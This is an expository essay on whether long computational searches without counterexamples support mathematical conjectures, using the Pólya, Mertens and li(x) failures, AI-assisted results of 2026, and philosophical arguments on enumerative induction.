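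A sequence that carries out a program can look random for a long time when it isn't, and no formula can give a point after which it is safe to stop checking. *Generalized Collatz Maps with Almost Bounded Orbits* (2021) extends Tao's theorem to a family of rules much like Collatz, but concludes from Conway's work that no computable test can cover all such rules. Coin flips therefore can't be a good model for every rule of this type. The case for using them on Collatz rests on the theorem about the first steps and on the match with computed data. Nobody knows whether the Collatz problem is itself undecidable.

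### From a bound to a probability

The random model of the primes, unlike a list of successful checks, gives an estimate of d, the chance that the smallest counterexample, if there is one, lies below the verification bound. The model puts nearly all the risk of a Goldbach exception below 10,000, so d is extremely close to 1.

The 470 trillion zeros don't measure how confident we should be in Goldbach's conjecture, because the chance that the model is missing something relevant is vastly larger than the chance it gives for an exception. The model would have failed badly for odd numbers, since an odd number can be the sum of two primes only if one of them is 2.

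Intermediate quantities matter because a check that records only "no exception" for 1,000,000 would give the same result whether that number could be written as a sum of two primes in one way or in 5,402, the actual count. The count shows how far 1,000,000 is from being a counterexample, and it could have contradicted the probability model, as the primes in short intervals contradicted Cramér's. Red-team results often record only whether an attack worked, though researchers are trying to build comparable estimates for neural networks. Even if such quantities match a probability model well, they test only the behaviour that the model describes. An exception with a cause outside the model could still lie far beyond any bound a computer has reached.

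## Conjectures that failed after long searches found nothing

Three conjectures about the primes passed every check anyone could run, and all three were false. The failures have a common cause, which makes counterexamples very rare but no rarer among large numbers than among small ones. One could therefore still turn up after a long search has found nothing. Goldbach's conjecture is different because, under the random model of the primes, nearly all the risk of a counterexample lies below 10,000.

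### Pólya's conjecture

In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, for every x from 2 upwards, at least half of the whole numbers from 1 to x have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. For example, 8 = 2 × 2 × 2 has an odd number of prime factors and 10 = 2 × 5 has an even number. The number 1 counts as even because it has none. Up to 10 there are five numbers of each kind. In symbols, λ(n) is −1 if n has an odd number of prime factors and +1 if it has an even number, L(x) is the sum of λ(n) for all n up to x, and the conjecture is that L(x) ≤ 0 for every x ≥ 2.

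Pólya's evidence for his conjecture was a set of calculations up to 1,500, according to Humphries (2011), in *The Distribution of Weighted Sums of the Liouville Function and Pólya's Conjecture*. Doubts first came from theory, when Albert Ingham proved in 1942 that the conjecture would imply an unlikely coincidence among the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. In 1958 Brian Haselgrove disproved the conjecture without finding a number at which it fails. His proof suggested that there was a counterexample near 1.8474 × 10^361, according to *A note on Pólya's observation concerning Liouville's function*.

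The first counterexample is much smaller. In *On Liouville's Function* (1960), Lehman pointed out that Haselgrove's method gave no upper limit on where the first failure might be. Lehman then used a faster way to calculate isolated values of L(x) and found a failure at 906,180,359. In 1980 Minoru Tanaka identified the smallest counterexample, 906,150,257.

Most numbers from there to 906,488,079 are also counterexamples, and a later scan up to 2.5 × 10^11 found none outside that stretch. A number drawn at random from the scanned range has at most about one chance in 740,000 of being a counterexample, so even a large random sample would probably have missed them all.

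Haselgrove disproved a similar conjecture by Pál Turán at the same time. It adds up λ(n)/n instead of λ(n) and says that the total never goes below zero. *Between the conjectures of Pólya and Turán* (2010) reports that Turán's conjecture first fails above 7 × 10^13. The two conjectures are very similar and have the same kind of disproof, but the numbers at which they first fail differ by a factor of more than 70,000.

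### The Mertens conjecture

The Möbius function μ(n) is 0 if n is divisible by a square larger than 1, and equals λ(n) otherwise. M(x) is the sum of μ(n) for all n up to x. In 1897 Franz Mertens calculated M(x) by hand up to 10,000 and conjectured that its absolute value stays below √x for every x above 1. All his values for x above 1 were within this limit, although M(x) would fall outside it about a fifth of the time if the nonzero values of μ(n) were coin flips.

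*Practical Computations of the Mertens Function* (Hurst, 2026) gives the history of the search. Von Sterneck extended the tables with selected values up to 5 million and proposed a limit half as large as Mertens's, ½√x, for x above 200. In 1963 Neubauer calculated every value up to 10^8, sampled beyond that, and found that von Sterneck's limit fails near 7.76 × 10^9, but found no violation of Mertens's. In 2018 Hurst's computation of every value reached 10^16. *A round of Pintz to celebrate oscillations in sums* (Johnston and Trudgian, 2025) reports that M(x) does not exceed 0.571√x in that range, except at a few values of x below 33. Hurst has since calculated M(10^24) and M(10^25), which are under 1% and about 8% of Mertens's limit.

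Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved the Mertens conjecture in 1985, but nobody has yet found a specific x at which it fails. Every search since then has found nothing, even though mathematicians knew that a counterexample existed.

Odlyzko and te Riele's data imply that the first counterexample to the Mertens conjecture is below e^(3.21 × 10^64). Later searches reduced the exponent to 1.59 × 10^40 in 2006 and 1.004 × 10^33 in 2014. Rozmarynowycz and Kim (2023), in *A new upper bound on the smallest counterexample to the Mertens conjecture*, lowered it to 1.017 × 10^29 using a personal laptop. The best bound so far is e^(1.96 × 10^19), from Kim and Nguyen (2025), in *On counterexamples to the Mertens conjecture*. A number of that size has about 8.5 billion billion digits, while the complete search stopped at a 17-digit number.

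### The prime count and li(x)

The logarithmic integral, li(x), is an estimate of π(x), the number of primes up to x. It adds up 1/log t, the density of primes near t, from 0 to x. The estimate always seemed slightly too high. *New bounds for the prime counting function π(x)* (2014) reports that Gauss compared the two up to 3,000,000 and conjectured that li(x) always stays larger than π(x). *A new bound for the smallest x with π(x) > li(x)* describes the numerical evidence by 1914 as "overwhelming".

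In 1914 J. E. Littlewood proved that π(x), the number of primes up to x, and its estimate li(x) overtake each other infinitely often, but his proof gave no way to work out where. In 1933 Stanley Skewes showed, assuming the Riemann hypothesis, that π(x) first overtakes li(x) before 10^(10^(10^34)). In 1955 he gave a bound of 10^(10^(10^964)) without that assumption. Lehman lowered the bound to about 10^1165 in 1966, and Bays and Hudson lowered it to 1.3982 × 10^316 in 1999. Near that value, π(x) is greater than li(x) for at least 10^154 consecutive whole numbers.

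That may be the first crossing. Bays and Hudson gave reasons for thinking so, which *Prime Number Races* describes as compelling, but *New bounds in R.S. Lehman's estimates for the difference π(x) − li(x)* (2025) still treats the question as open and lists possible earlier crossings near 10^176, 10^179, 10^190, 10^260 and 10^298. Computation has ruled out a crossing below 10^19.

### Waves that seldom line up

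All three failures come from the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, a function of complex numbers that encodes how the primes are distributed. The zeros that matter here have real part 1/2, and their heights γ (their imaginary parts) begin 14.13, 21.02, 25.01. Each one contributes a wave to the prime count. Alamadhi, Planat and Solé (2011), in *Chebyshev's bias and generalized Riemann hypothesis*, give the formula

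li(x) − π(x) ≈ (√x / log x) × [1 + 2 × the sum of sin(γ log x)/γ over all the heights γ].

The 1 comes from the squares of primes and keeps li(x) ahead on average. π(x) overtakes li(x) only when the waves add up to less than −1. The largest wave reaches only 0.14, and if the 20 largest were all at their minimum at the same x, they would total −0.98. A reversal therefore needs a great many waves to be low together. The sum of 1/γ over all the heights grows without limit, so there are always enough waves to bring the total below −1.

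The overcounts in *Prime Number Races* make a good test of the formula. Dividing each one by √x / log x leaves the quantity in square brackets:

| x | li(x) − π(x) | Divided by √x / log x |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^9 | 1,700 | 1.11 |
| 10^10 | 3,103 | 0.71 |
| 10^11 | 11,587 | 0.93 |
| 10^12 | 38,262 | 1.06 |

The lead of li(x) grows in the middle column, but not relative to the fluctuations that could erase it. By contrast, the number of ways to write an even number as a sum of two primes keeps growing compared with the fluctuations that would have to cancel it.

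Similar formulas hold for the other two conjectures. L(x)/√x is a negative constant plus waves, and M(x)/√x consists of waves alone. If no combination of the waves' heights with whole-number coefficients (not all zero) adds up to exactly 0, then by a theorem of Kronecker any finite set of the waves will come as close as one likes to lining up. The linear independence hypothesis is the claim that no such combination exists. Ingham showed that Pólya's conjecture and the Mertens conjecture both require such combinations to exist, which nobody had any reason to expect.

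Odlyzko and te Riele looked for a value of y = log x at which the largest waves in M(x)/√x all peak together. They turned this into a problem about a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Each grid point corresponds to a value of y, and its distance from a target point measures how far the waves are from lining up. They found a point close to the target using LLL, an algorithm published in 1982. Kim and Nguyen used newer algorithms on a lattice built from 140 waves, listed 17,406 candidate points and found one at y ≈ 1.96 × 10^19 where a smoothed version of M(x)/√x is about −1.007. A theorem by János Pintz, which Saouter and te Riele later sharpened, then guarantees a counterexample below e^(y + √y), where the exponent is still about 1.96 × 10^19 because √y is tiny compared with y.

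This also explains why longer tables were unlikely to help. In 2004 Kotnik and van de Lune proposed that the peaks of M(x)/√x grow like half the square root of log log log x. Their formula gives 0.566 at 10^16, close to the observed maximum of 0.571, and only 0.576 at 10^19, a thousand times further. It reaches 1 at about e^(5.15 × 10^23). Kim and Nguyen argue that their much earlier counterexample makes the formula less credible. The exponent at their point is 26,000 times smaller, but the formula gives 0.97 there, which is only about 3% too low.

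### How rare the reversals are

In 1994 Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak calculated how often π(x) is ahead of li(x). They measured this by logarithmic density, which gives each x a weight of 1/x, as in Tao's theorem on Collatz sequences. The answer was 0.00000026, or about one part in 3.8 million. Calculations of this kind suggest that the rarer the exceptions are, the later they start:

| Belief | Logarithmic density of exceptions | First exception |
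| --- | --- | --- |
| Primes of the form 4k + 3 stay ahead of those of the form 4k + 1 | 0.0041 | 26,861 |
| Pólya's conjecture | about 0.00012 (a heuristic estimate) | 906,150,257 |
| li(x) stays ahead of π(x) | 0.00000026 | between 10^19 and 1.4 × 10^316 |

The density also gives a rough value for d, the chance that a search would have found a failure. *A new bound for the smallest x with π(x) > li(x)* places its reversal in an interval 0.00032 wide on the scale of log x. If reversals usually last about that long, the density implies one about every 1,200 units of log x. The check to 10^19 covers 44 units, so d is around 4%, and finding nothing should barely have changed anyone's mind. The known reversal is near log x = 728, which is roughly consistent with this estimate.

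Rubinstein and Sarnak assumed the Riemann hypothesis and the linear independence hypothesis. The Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the relevant zeros have real part 1/2, is now a theorem. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026, found with the company's AI model Claude and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof as correct. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that Rubinstein's separate check found no errors. The proof also covers the generalised version for Dirichlet L-functions, which the figure for the 4k + 1 and 4k + 3 primes had assumed.

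Linear independence remains a conjecture. *The centre of mass of the primes* (2026) still lists it as an assumption behind the density. *Chebyshev's bias without linear independence* (2025) explains without this assumption why one class of primes leads another, but only by counting primes with weights.

Much of the numerical support for linear independence is itself a null result. Kim and Nguyen cite a computation by Best and Trudgian that found no linear relation with coefficients up to 4,976 among 500 zeros. Humphries considered an earlier search of this kind weak evidence, since there are infinitely many zeros.

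### Six conjectures settled in 2026

Proofs found with AI settled several famous conjectures in 2026. Some had survived many attempts to refute them, so the results are a test of how much trust those failed attempts justified. Of the best-known conjectures, three were false and three were true.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions with three variables each. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) time on n variables, for some fixed c above zero. Each extra variable would then multiply the work by at least a fixed factor. For 27 years, nobody found an algorithm that beat this bound. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published one. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) credits the discovery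 to an internal research version of Claude.

Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the exponent in OpenAI's running time as a constant times n log log n/√(log n). The factor multiplying n shrinks towards zero very slowly. Leaving the constant aside, it is 0.71 for a million variables and still 0.36 for 10^100. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's algorithm is faster than brute force only above 10^10,000 variables. Timing real programs on real formulas could never have shown that the hypothesis was false, just as longer tables of M(x) could not have disproved Mertens's conjecture.

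Researchers knew that failed attempts were weak support for conjectures like this one. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a draft from two years earlier about why people believe that certain problems have no fast algorithm. The first reason listed for each conjecture is that many people had tried to find a fast algorithm, with the comment, "This is not mathematical evidence but it is worth noting." For P ≠ NP, the draft also gives an argument described as more convincing, that a fast algorithm for one problem would give fast algorithms for thousands of others. It gives no comparable argument for some of the other conjectures.

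In his 1946 unit distance conjecture, Paul Erdős proposed that the number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points in a plane can grow only barely faster than n. For 80 years, the arrangements with the most such pairs that anyone found came from grids, which stay within that limit. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026, and The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

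The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that use polynomial formulas to turn a list of n complex numbers into another list of n. If a map's Jacobian determinant is never zero, the map is reversible near every point. The conjecture said that the map must then be reversible as a whole, with polynomial formulas for the inverse. Nobody had found a counterexample since 1939, and in two dimensions mathematicians had proved that any counterexample would have to be complicated. For instance, Guccione, Guccione and Valqui (2014) prove in *On the shape of possible counterexamples to the Jacobian Conjecture* that the degrees of a counterexample's two polynomials must have a common factor of at least 16.

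On 20 July 2026 Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. It also disproves the conjecture in every higher dimension, because the map can be extended by leaving the extra coordinates unchanged, but it doesn't settle the two-dimensional case. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the counterexample by computer and noted that Alpöge credited Claude Fable with work that led to the map. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (Cook, 2026) identifies the model as Fable 5, whose safeguards testers had attacked for thousands of hours.

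Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), called the counterexample extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to turn up by brute force. A brute-force search would have too many candidates to check. One of the three polynomials printed in Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* has degree 7, and a polynomial of that degree in three variables can have 120 terms. Even with only the coefficients −1, 0 and 1, there are more than 10^171 ways to choose three such polynomials, and the actual counterexample also uses larger coefficients.

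The null evidence pointed the right way for the other three:

- **The Riemann hypothesis.** Computers had located trillions of zeros, and every one had real part 1/2.
- **The Unique Games Conjecture.** It implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate solutions is as hard as any problem in the class NP. Nobody had found a fast algorithm that would refute it since Subhash Khot proposed it in 2002. OpenAI released a proof in October 2026, which Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse*.
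- **VP ≠ VNP.** This is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, open since the late 1970s. It implies that the permanent, a close relative of the determinant of a matrix, has no method of calculation that uses only polynomially many additions and multiplications. Nobody had found such a method in more than four decades. Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs in November 2026, as Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

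The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that M(x) eventually stays below x^(1/2 + ε) for every positive ε. The Mertens conjecture makes the stronger claim that M(x) stays below x^(1/2) itself. Every table of M(x) fitted both claims, and no table that a computer could produce was likely to show that the Mertens conjecture is false.

### Searches are relative to their methods

Hurst's 2018 search of every value of M(x) up to 10^16 took seven and a half months and found no counterexample. Kim and Nguyen's best result took about half a day on a single processor core. Their method was aimed at the way the conjecture fails, while Hurst's search could have found a counterexample only if there was one no larger than 10^16. For the Mertens conjecture, d was therefore close to zero for Hurst's kind of search and high for Kim and Nguyen's.

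The same is true of the conjectures that fell in 2026. The failure of human mathematicians to find a faster algorithm for 3-SAT was evidence about what they could find with the ideas they had. Once a refutation existed, two researchers posted shorter proofs within days, and a month later *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) described a simpler refutation still. The faster algorithm could probably have been found with known mathematics some time earlier. The Jacobian counterexample is short enough that someone could have checked it by hand in 1939, which shows that a counterexample can be easy to check and still hard to find.

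How hard people looked for a counterexample also matters. Cook wondered whether most mathematicians had been trying to prove the Jacobian conjecture or to disprove it. If nearly all of them were trying to prove it, people searched for a counterexample much less than the decades without one suggest.

### Why the famous failures give no base rate

The cases here can't show what share of conjectures with long records of successful checks eventually fail.

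The Pólya, Mertens and li(x) conjectures became famous because they failed late. A conjecture that fails at a small number doesn't get a name, and a true one may stay open for centuries without counting as a success. Philosophers who cite these cases as warnings are drawing on examples that people collected because they were surprising. The cases also aren't independent. All three depend on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, so they are closer to one example of a late failure than to three.

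The even split in 2026 has similar problems. The count includes only six famous conjectures that AI systems managed to settle. It omits unsolved conjectures, such as Goldbach's and Collatz, and the many obscure ones that nobody thought worth reporting. A much longer list can have the same fault. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, mentions an October release in which OpenAI published 377 results, but a list of results leaves out the problems on which the model made no progress.

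Whether a conjecture is true or false can also affect how easy it is to settle. Three polynomials were enough to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, whereas the first proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to about 17 million lines of code. If false conjectures are generally easier to settle than true ones, they will be overrepresented among the settled cases.

To get a usable estimate of how often conjectures fail after long searches, someone would have to fix a list of conjectures in advance, record how far and by what method each had been checked, and follow all of them, including those that stayed open. The rate would still apply only to similar conjectures. A late failure is much less surprising for a claim about the sign of a sum of waves than for one like Goldbach's, where larger even numbers tend to have more ways to be written as a sum of two primes.

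## Whether checked cases support a general claim

George Pólya had checked 1,500 numbers when he published the conjecture that fails at 906,150,257. Philosophers disagree about whether those cases gave him any reason to believe it. Scientists routinely infer "every case" from "every case so far", which is called enumerative induction, and mathematicians seem to do the same. *Confirming Mathematical Conjectures by Analogy* (2022) reports that mathematicians often count a very large sample of positive cases as real support, even though several conjectures with such samples turned out to be false.

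### Frege's complaint and Baker's first argument

The logician Gottlob Frege thought induction was poorly suited to arithmetic. In 1884 he pointed out that ordinary inductions assume one place or moment is as good as any other, so a result should hold elsewhere under the same conditions. He wrote that position in the number series is "not a matter of indifference like position in space". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-Deductive Methods in Mathematics*, Frege took his examples from Leibniz: three and six are triangular numbers, four and nine are squares, and eight is a cube. Learning that eight is a cube gives no reason to expect that nine is also a cube.

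The philosopher Alan Baker (2007), in *Is There A Problem Of Induction For Mathematics?*, turned this complaint into an argument that nobody can choose a varied sample of numbers. Baker allowed that neither the infinity of the numbers nor their variety is enough to rule out induction, since the universe may be infinite too, and a scientist can choose a varied sample from a varied population. But every number that anyone can test is what Baker calls minute, meaning that a person could write it in ordinary decimal notation with at most one layer of exponents. Infinitely many numbers are not minute, and size affects the properties of numbers. For example, there are 16 primes between 200 and 300, but a stretch of that length just above 10^10 has only about four on average.

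So the checked cases are a biased sample and an infinitesimal part of the whole. Baker concluded that they should carry no weight, which is a much stronger claim than that they should carry little.

Baker also thought mathematicians don't really rely on checked cases, even where they appear to. Their confidence in Goldbach's conjecture rose sharply after 1894, when Georg Cantor published a table of the number of ways to write each even number up to 1,000 as a sum of two primes. The number of ways tends to grow as the even numbers get larger, so the smallest even numbers are the most likely to fail. For this one conjecture, Baker accepted that the bias toward small numbers makes the evidence stronger.

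### Objections to the first argument

Sean Walsh and Daniel Waxman object that scientists' samples have much the same bias, because every observed raven was close to us in space and time. Baker replies that nobody has a prior reason to think closeness to us changes how ravens behave, whereas mathematicians already know that size changes how numbers behave. Baker seems right about this difference, but *Chance and the Continuum Hypothesis* (2021) points out that some property always separates observed cases from unobserved ones, and that inductions over varied domains can still be highly reliable.

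Franklin (2020), in *Bayesian perspectives on mathematical practice*, limits the damage in another way. Baker's argument applies only to conclusions about all numbers. Someone who infers from the first million digits of π that the second million will also look random is still dealing with small numbers. Franklin adds that a biased sample can be worth something. White swans all over Europe are some evidence that swans elsewhere are white. (Australia's are black, so this is a case of real support for a false conclusion.)

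Baker also draws the dividing line in the wrong place. To show that minuteness matters, Baker needed a claim that holds for every minute number but fails for some larger one. The only candidate Baker offered was the claim that li(x) always exceeds the number of primes up to x. Even that depended on the Riemann hypothesis being false, because the only upper bound Baker then had on the first counterexample in that case was too large to be minute. As William D'Alessandro pointed out, the bound has since come down to about 10^316 without assuming the hypothesis is true or false, so this claim fails at a minute number too. The Mertens conjecture doesn't help, because its first counterexample lies below e^(1.96 × 10^19), which is 10 raised to a 19-digit power and therefore minute.

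Baker could rescue the argument by drawing the line lower, at the largest number people can check up to instead of the largest they could write down. For a working mathematician, numbers beyond either limit are equally remote. Nobody can check every number up to 10^30, let alone 10^316, and several conjectures hold as far as anyone can check but fail for larger numbers.

### Why small numbers might be the harder test

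In *Enumerative Induction in Mathematics*, Baker (2024) still thinks the sample is biased but no longer thinks the bias makes it worthless. If 1,000 professional athletes all fall within a proposed limit on human strength, that is better evidence for the limit than 1,000 people chosen at random would be, because athletes are the people most likely to exceed it. Baker now thinks the numbers from 1 to 1,000 are like the athletes because they are more likely than larger numbers to be counterexamples.

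Small numbers are a good place to look for counterexamples, partly because special properties are more common among them. The first thousand numbers include 31 squares and 168 primes. Above 250,000 there are runs of 1,000 numbers without a square, and around 10^15 there are runs of 1,000 without a prime. If some huge number is a counterexample to a conjecture because it is a square, a small square will probably be one too, and someone will have found it.

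Small numbers also include many boundary cases, meaning the smallest numbers with some property, and general claims often fail at these extremes. Goldbach's conjecture covers only even numbers above 2 because it fails at 2, the smallest positive even number and the only even prime. Rare combinations of properties also turn up early. For example, the only Fibonacci numbers that are also squares are 0, 1 and 144.

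Baker finds support in what mathematicians do. They start with the smallest numbers and work upwards, and they rarely test a random thousand numbers below a million instead, which would be odd if small numbers made a sample worse. This is the weakest part of the case, because small numbers take little computation to test, as Baker admits, and people do test larger ones when they can. Elsenhans tested the Collatz conjecture on random billion-digit numbers, and Deshouillers and colleagues tested Goldbach's conjecture in scattered intervals up to about 10^300. Corfield's *Bayesianism in Mathematics* describes similar work on the Riemann hypothesis, in which people checked 100 million zeros around the 10^20th. Corfield thought these added a little more credibility than the next 100 million would have.

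The crowding of properties among small numbers also has a drawback, because it makes patterns appear by accident. *Some Fundamental Theorems in Mathematics* (2018) quotes a law from the mathematician Richard Guy: "There aren't enough small numbers to meet the many demands made of them." Every odd number up to 10 is either a prime or a square, but 15 is neither. Pierre de Fermat conjectured that 2^(2^n) + 1 is always prime after checking n = 0 to 4, but for n = 5 it equals 641 × 6,700,417. Checking every n up to 1,000 would have turned up a counterexample to each pattern, so these examples don't contradict Baker, who asks for at least a few hundred cases. But they show that the first few numbers can make a false claim look true as easily as they can expose it.

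Mathematicians also shape their conjectures around small cases. Goldbach's conjecture leaves out 2 because it would fail there. Pólya noticed his pattern in the numbers up to 100, then extended the calculation to 1,500. The cases that suggested the conjecture could not have refuted it, so Pólya's test began at 101, after most of the boundary cases that Baker values.

### Whether late counterexamples refute the new view

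Baker's own leading example is Pólya's conjecture, which is false. Baker replies that evidence can support a claim that later proves false, and that Pólya was still justified in looking for a proof. This is correct, but Baker could say the same however many such conjectures proved false. It is more useful to ask whether the small numbers were a hard test of this particular conjecture.

Pólya's conjecture could have failed at several of the checked cases. It says that numbers with an even count of prime factors never outnumber those with an odd count. The totals are tied at 2, 4, 6, 10, 16, 26, 40 and 96, and at each tie the conjecture would have failed if the next number had had an even count. The next numbers are 3, 5, 7, 11, 17, 27, 41 and 97, and all have an odd count.

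But the failure had nothing to do with the kind of difficulty that Baker describes. The number 906,150,257 is a counterexample because of a running total over all the numbers up to it, not because of any special property of its own. No small number could stand in for it in the way that a small square stands in for a large one. The Mertens conjecture and the li(x) conjecture fail in the same way.

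Baker allows exceptions. One is for claims with few small instances, such as the claim that all perfect numbers (numbers equal to the sum of their smaller divisors) are even, since only 6, 28 and 496 are below 1,000. Another is for claims that are more likely to fail as numbers grow, such as the claim that no number is a sum of two positive cubes in three different ways. Larger numbers have more chances to be such a sum, and the first that is one is 87,539,319. Pólya's conjecture fits neither exception, because it has an instance at every number and its counterexamples are rare everywhere and don't become steadily more common.

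The late failures therefore don't refute the claim that small cases can support a conjecture. But they show that Baker needs another exception, for claims about running totals, and this exception would cover the example Baker uses to introduce the problem. Goldbach's conjecture is a much better example. Paseau (2023), in *Non-deductive justification in mathematics*, compares it to a climber who is already past the steepest part of the mountain.

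### Giving a conjecture a probability

Pólya later defended this kind of reasoning in a 1954 book, though without mentioning his own failed conjecture. His basic pattern is that a conjecture becomes more likely when one of its consequences turns out to be true. A checked case is the simplest kind of consequence. Pólya thought everyone should agree that a true consequence makes the conjecture more likely, but that experts could reasonably disagree about how much.

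Franklin goes further and treats how strongly evidence supports a conjecture as a matter of logic. In this view, a body of evidence supports a conclusion to a definite degree, even if no one can put a number on it.

Giving probabilities to mathematical claims raises a difficulty. If Goldbach's conjecture follows from the axioms of arithmetic, a perfect reasoner who is certain of the axioms should also be certain of the conjecture, and needs no evidence for it. Corfield answers that mathematicians aren't perfect reasoners. When computers had calculated π only to its 206 billionth digit, one in ten was a sensible probability for the trillionth digit being 9, even though the definition of π already determined that digit. Franklin makes a similar point, that evidence can support a conclusion inductively even if the evidence also implies the conclusion by a proof nobody has found.

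On this approach, how surprising the checked cases are matters more than how many there are. Corfield's best example links two distant parts of mathematics. The j-function, from the nineteenth-century study of elliptic curves, has coefficients that include 196,884 and 21,493,760. The monster group, an enormous structure from the theory of symmetry, has basic dimensions that include 1, 196,883 and 21,296,876. The first coefficient is 196,883 + 1, and the second is 21,296,876 + 196,883 + 1. By Corfield's account, three or four such sums made a connection almost certain, long before Richard Borcherds explained it. Billions of checks have given some other conjectures less support, because those checks would probably have come out the same way if the conjecture were false.

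Franklin's main example was the Riemann hypothesis, still open in 2020. The number of zeros checked had grown from 15 in 1903 to 3 trillion, but Franklin thought experts were nearly certain of the hypothesis mostly for other reasons, such as its links with the distribution of primes.

Checked cases cannot support a general claim that starts with a probability of zero, and Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession implies that starting point for a claim about infinitely many cases. Laplace imagined drawing balls from a bag with an unknown mixture of black and white. After m white balls and no black ones, the probability that the next n are all white is (m + 1)/(m + n + 1). *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) applies the rule to Goldbach's conjecture, which has been confirmed in about 2 × 10^18 cases. The next case is then almost certain to conform, but the probability that the next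 2 × 10^18 cases all conform is only about 50%. The probability that the next n cases all conform approaches zero as n grows.

A small change in the starting probabilities reverses the result. If someone initially gives the conjecture itself a 50% chance and Laplace's bag the other 50%, then after m successes the odds on the conjecture are m + 1 to 1, which for Goldbach is about 2 × 10^18 to 1. Both calculations assume what Frege denied, that numbers are like balls in a bag, with exceptions scattered evenly and order irrelevant.

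### Paseau's three kinds of doubt about size

Paseau (2021), in *Arithmetic, enumerative induction and size bias*, keeps the order of the numbers and asks what is supposed to be wrong with small ones. An analogy is a vaccine that has worked in a trial on children under ten. One critic might think that older participants are always better, so people in their forties are preferable to people in their thirties. Another might think only that young children are peculiar, and accept adults of any age. A third might object to any trial confined to a single age group. Someone could doubt inductions from small numbers for the same three kinds of reason.

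Paseau argues mathematically that larger instances are not always better evidence. The probability that every number conforms to the conjecture is the product of the probabilities that each one does, given that all the earlier ones do. If each number were more likely to fail than the one before, the product would be zero, and no amount of checking could raise it. Anyone who gives the conjecture some chance must therefore think that, for any particular unchecked number, all but finitely many numbers are less likely to fail.

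In one of Paseau's examples, the probabilities that a conjecture holds for the first three numbers are about 79%, 93% and 97%, and they keep rising for later numbers, which gives the whole conjecture a starting probability of 71%. Checking the first number raises the conjecture's probability to 89%, checking the second raises it to 96%, and checking the third raises it to almost 99%. Checking all the remaining numbers can add only about 1 percentage point more.

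The view that small numbers are peculiar is consistent, but it has an awkward consequence. Suppose that checking all the small numbers raises belief in a conjecture only from 70% to 70.1%, and that we divide the rest of the number line into blocks of the same length. Paseau calculates that at most 248 of these infinitely many blocks can be riskier than the block of small numbers. So if the small numbers are a poor test, nearly every other block is no better, and the smallness of the numbers can't be the problem.

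Paseau thinks this argument does not count against the critic who wants a representative sample. That critic can say that each block on its own is weak evidence and that only a wide spread of blocks would be convincing. Paseau recommends this position, which is close to Baker's original one, to anyone who wants to remain sceptical about size.

Paseau also thinks the dispute matters less often than it seems to, because mathematicians rarely have only checked cases to go on. For Goldbach's conjecture they also have Cantor's growing counts, and for some conjectures they have a theorem that covers every sufficiently large number, as they did for sums of three primes before Helfgott finished the proof.

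The mathematical argument proves that nearly all the value of checking lies in some initial stretch of the numbers, but it leaves a large gap because it doesn't show where that stretch ends. The stretch might end at 1,000, or so far out that every search to date has covered only a tiny part of it.

### The size of the smallest counterexample

We also need a prior over size, meaning an opinion, held before the search, about how large the smallest counterexample would be if there were one. Suppose the odds on a conjecture start even and a computer has checked every number of up to 21 digits, as Barina's project has for Collatz. The odds that a counterexample exists are then multiplied by 1 − d, where d is the prior probability that the smallest counterexample, if it exists, has at most 21 digits.

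If every length from 1 to 100 digits is equally likely, d is 21/100. The odds of a counterexample fall from 1 to 0.79, and the probability of the conjecture rises to 1/1.79, or about 56%. If each extra digit halves the probability instead, the chance of a length above 21 digits is 1/2^21, and the probability of the conjecture rises to about 99.99995%.

| Prior over the smallest counterexample | d | Belief in the conjecture after the search |
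| --- | --- | --- |
| Every number of up to 100 digits is equally likely | 10^−79 | 50% |
| Every length from 1 to 1,000,000 digits is equally likely | 0.000021 | 50.0005% |
| Every length from 1 to 100 digits is equally likely | 0.21 | 55.9% |
| Each extra digit makes a length 10% less likely | 0.89 | 90.1% |
| Each extra digit makes a length 50% less likely | 0.9999995 | 99.99995% |

The same search, in every row, covers one in 10^79 of the numbers with up to 100 digits and a vanishing share of all numbers, yet belief in the conjecture after the search ranges from 50% to near certainty. The fraction of cases checked equals d only in the top row, where every number is equally likely to be the smallest counterexample, and hardly anyone has a reason to believe that.

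A longer search doesn't settle the disagreement either. Checking all the 22-digit numbers would take about ten times as much work as all the earlier checks combined. If the smallest counterexample, supposing there is one, is equally likely to have any number of digits up to 100, finding none among the 22-digit numbers would raise belief in the claim from 55.9% to 56.2%.

This table covers most of the philosophical dispute. Baker's argument of 2007 suits a prior so spread out that no feasible search could rule out much of it, while the argument of 2024 suits one with a substantial share of its weight below 1,000. Paseau's argument rules out a prior that is flat over all lengths, because infinitely many equal chances can't add up to 1, but it allows one that is flat up to a million digits.

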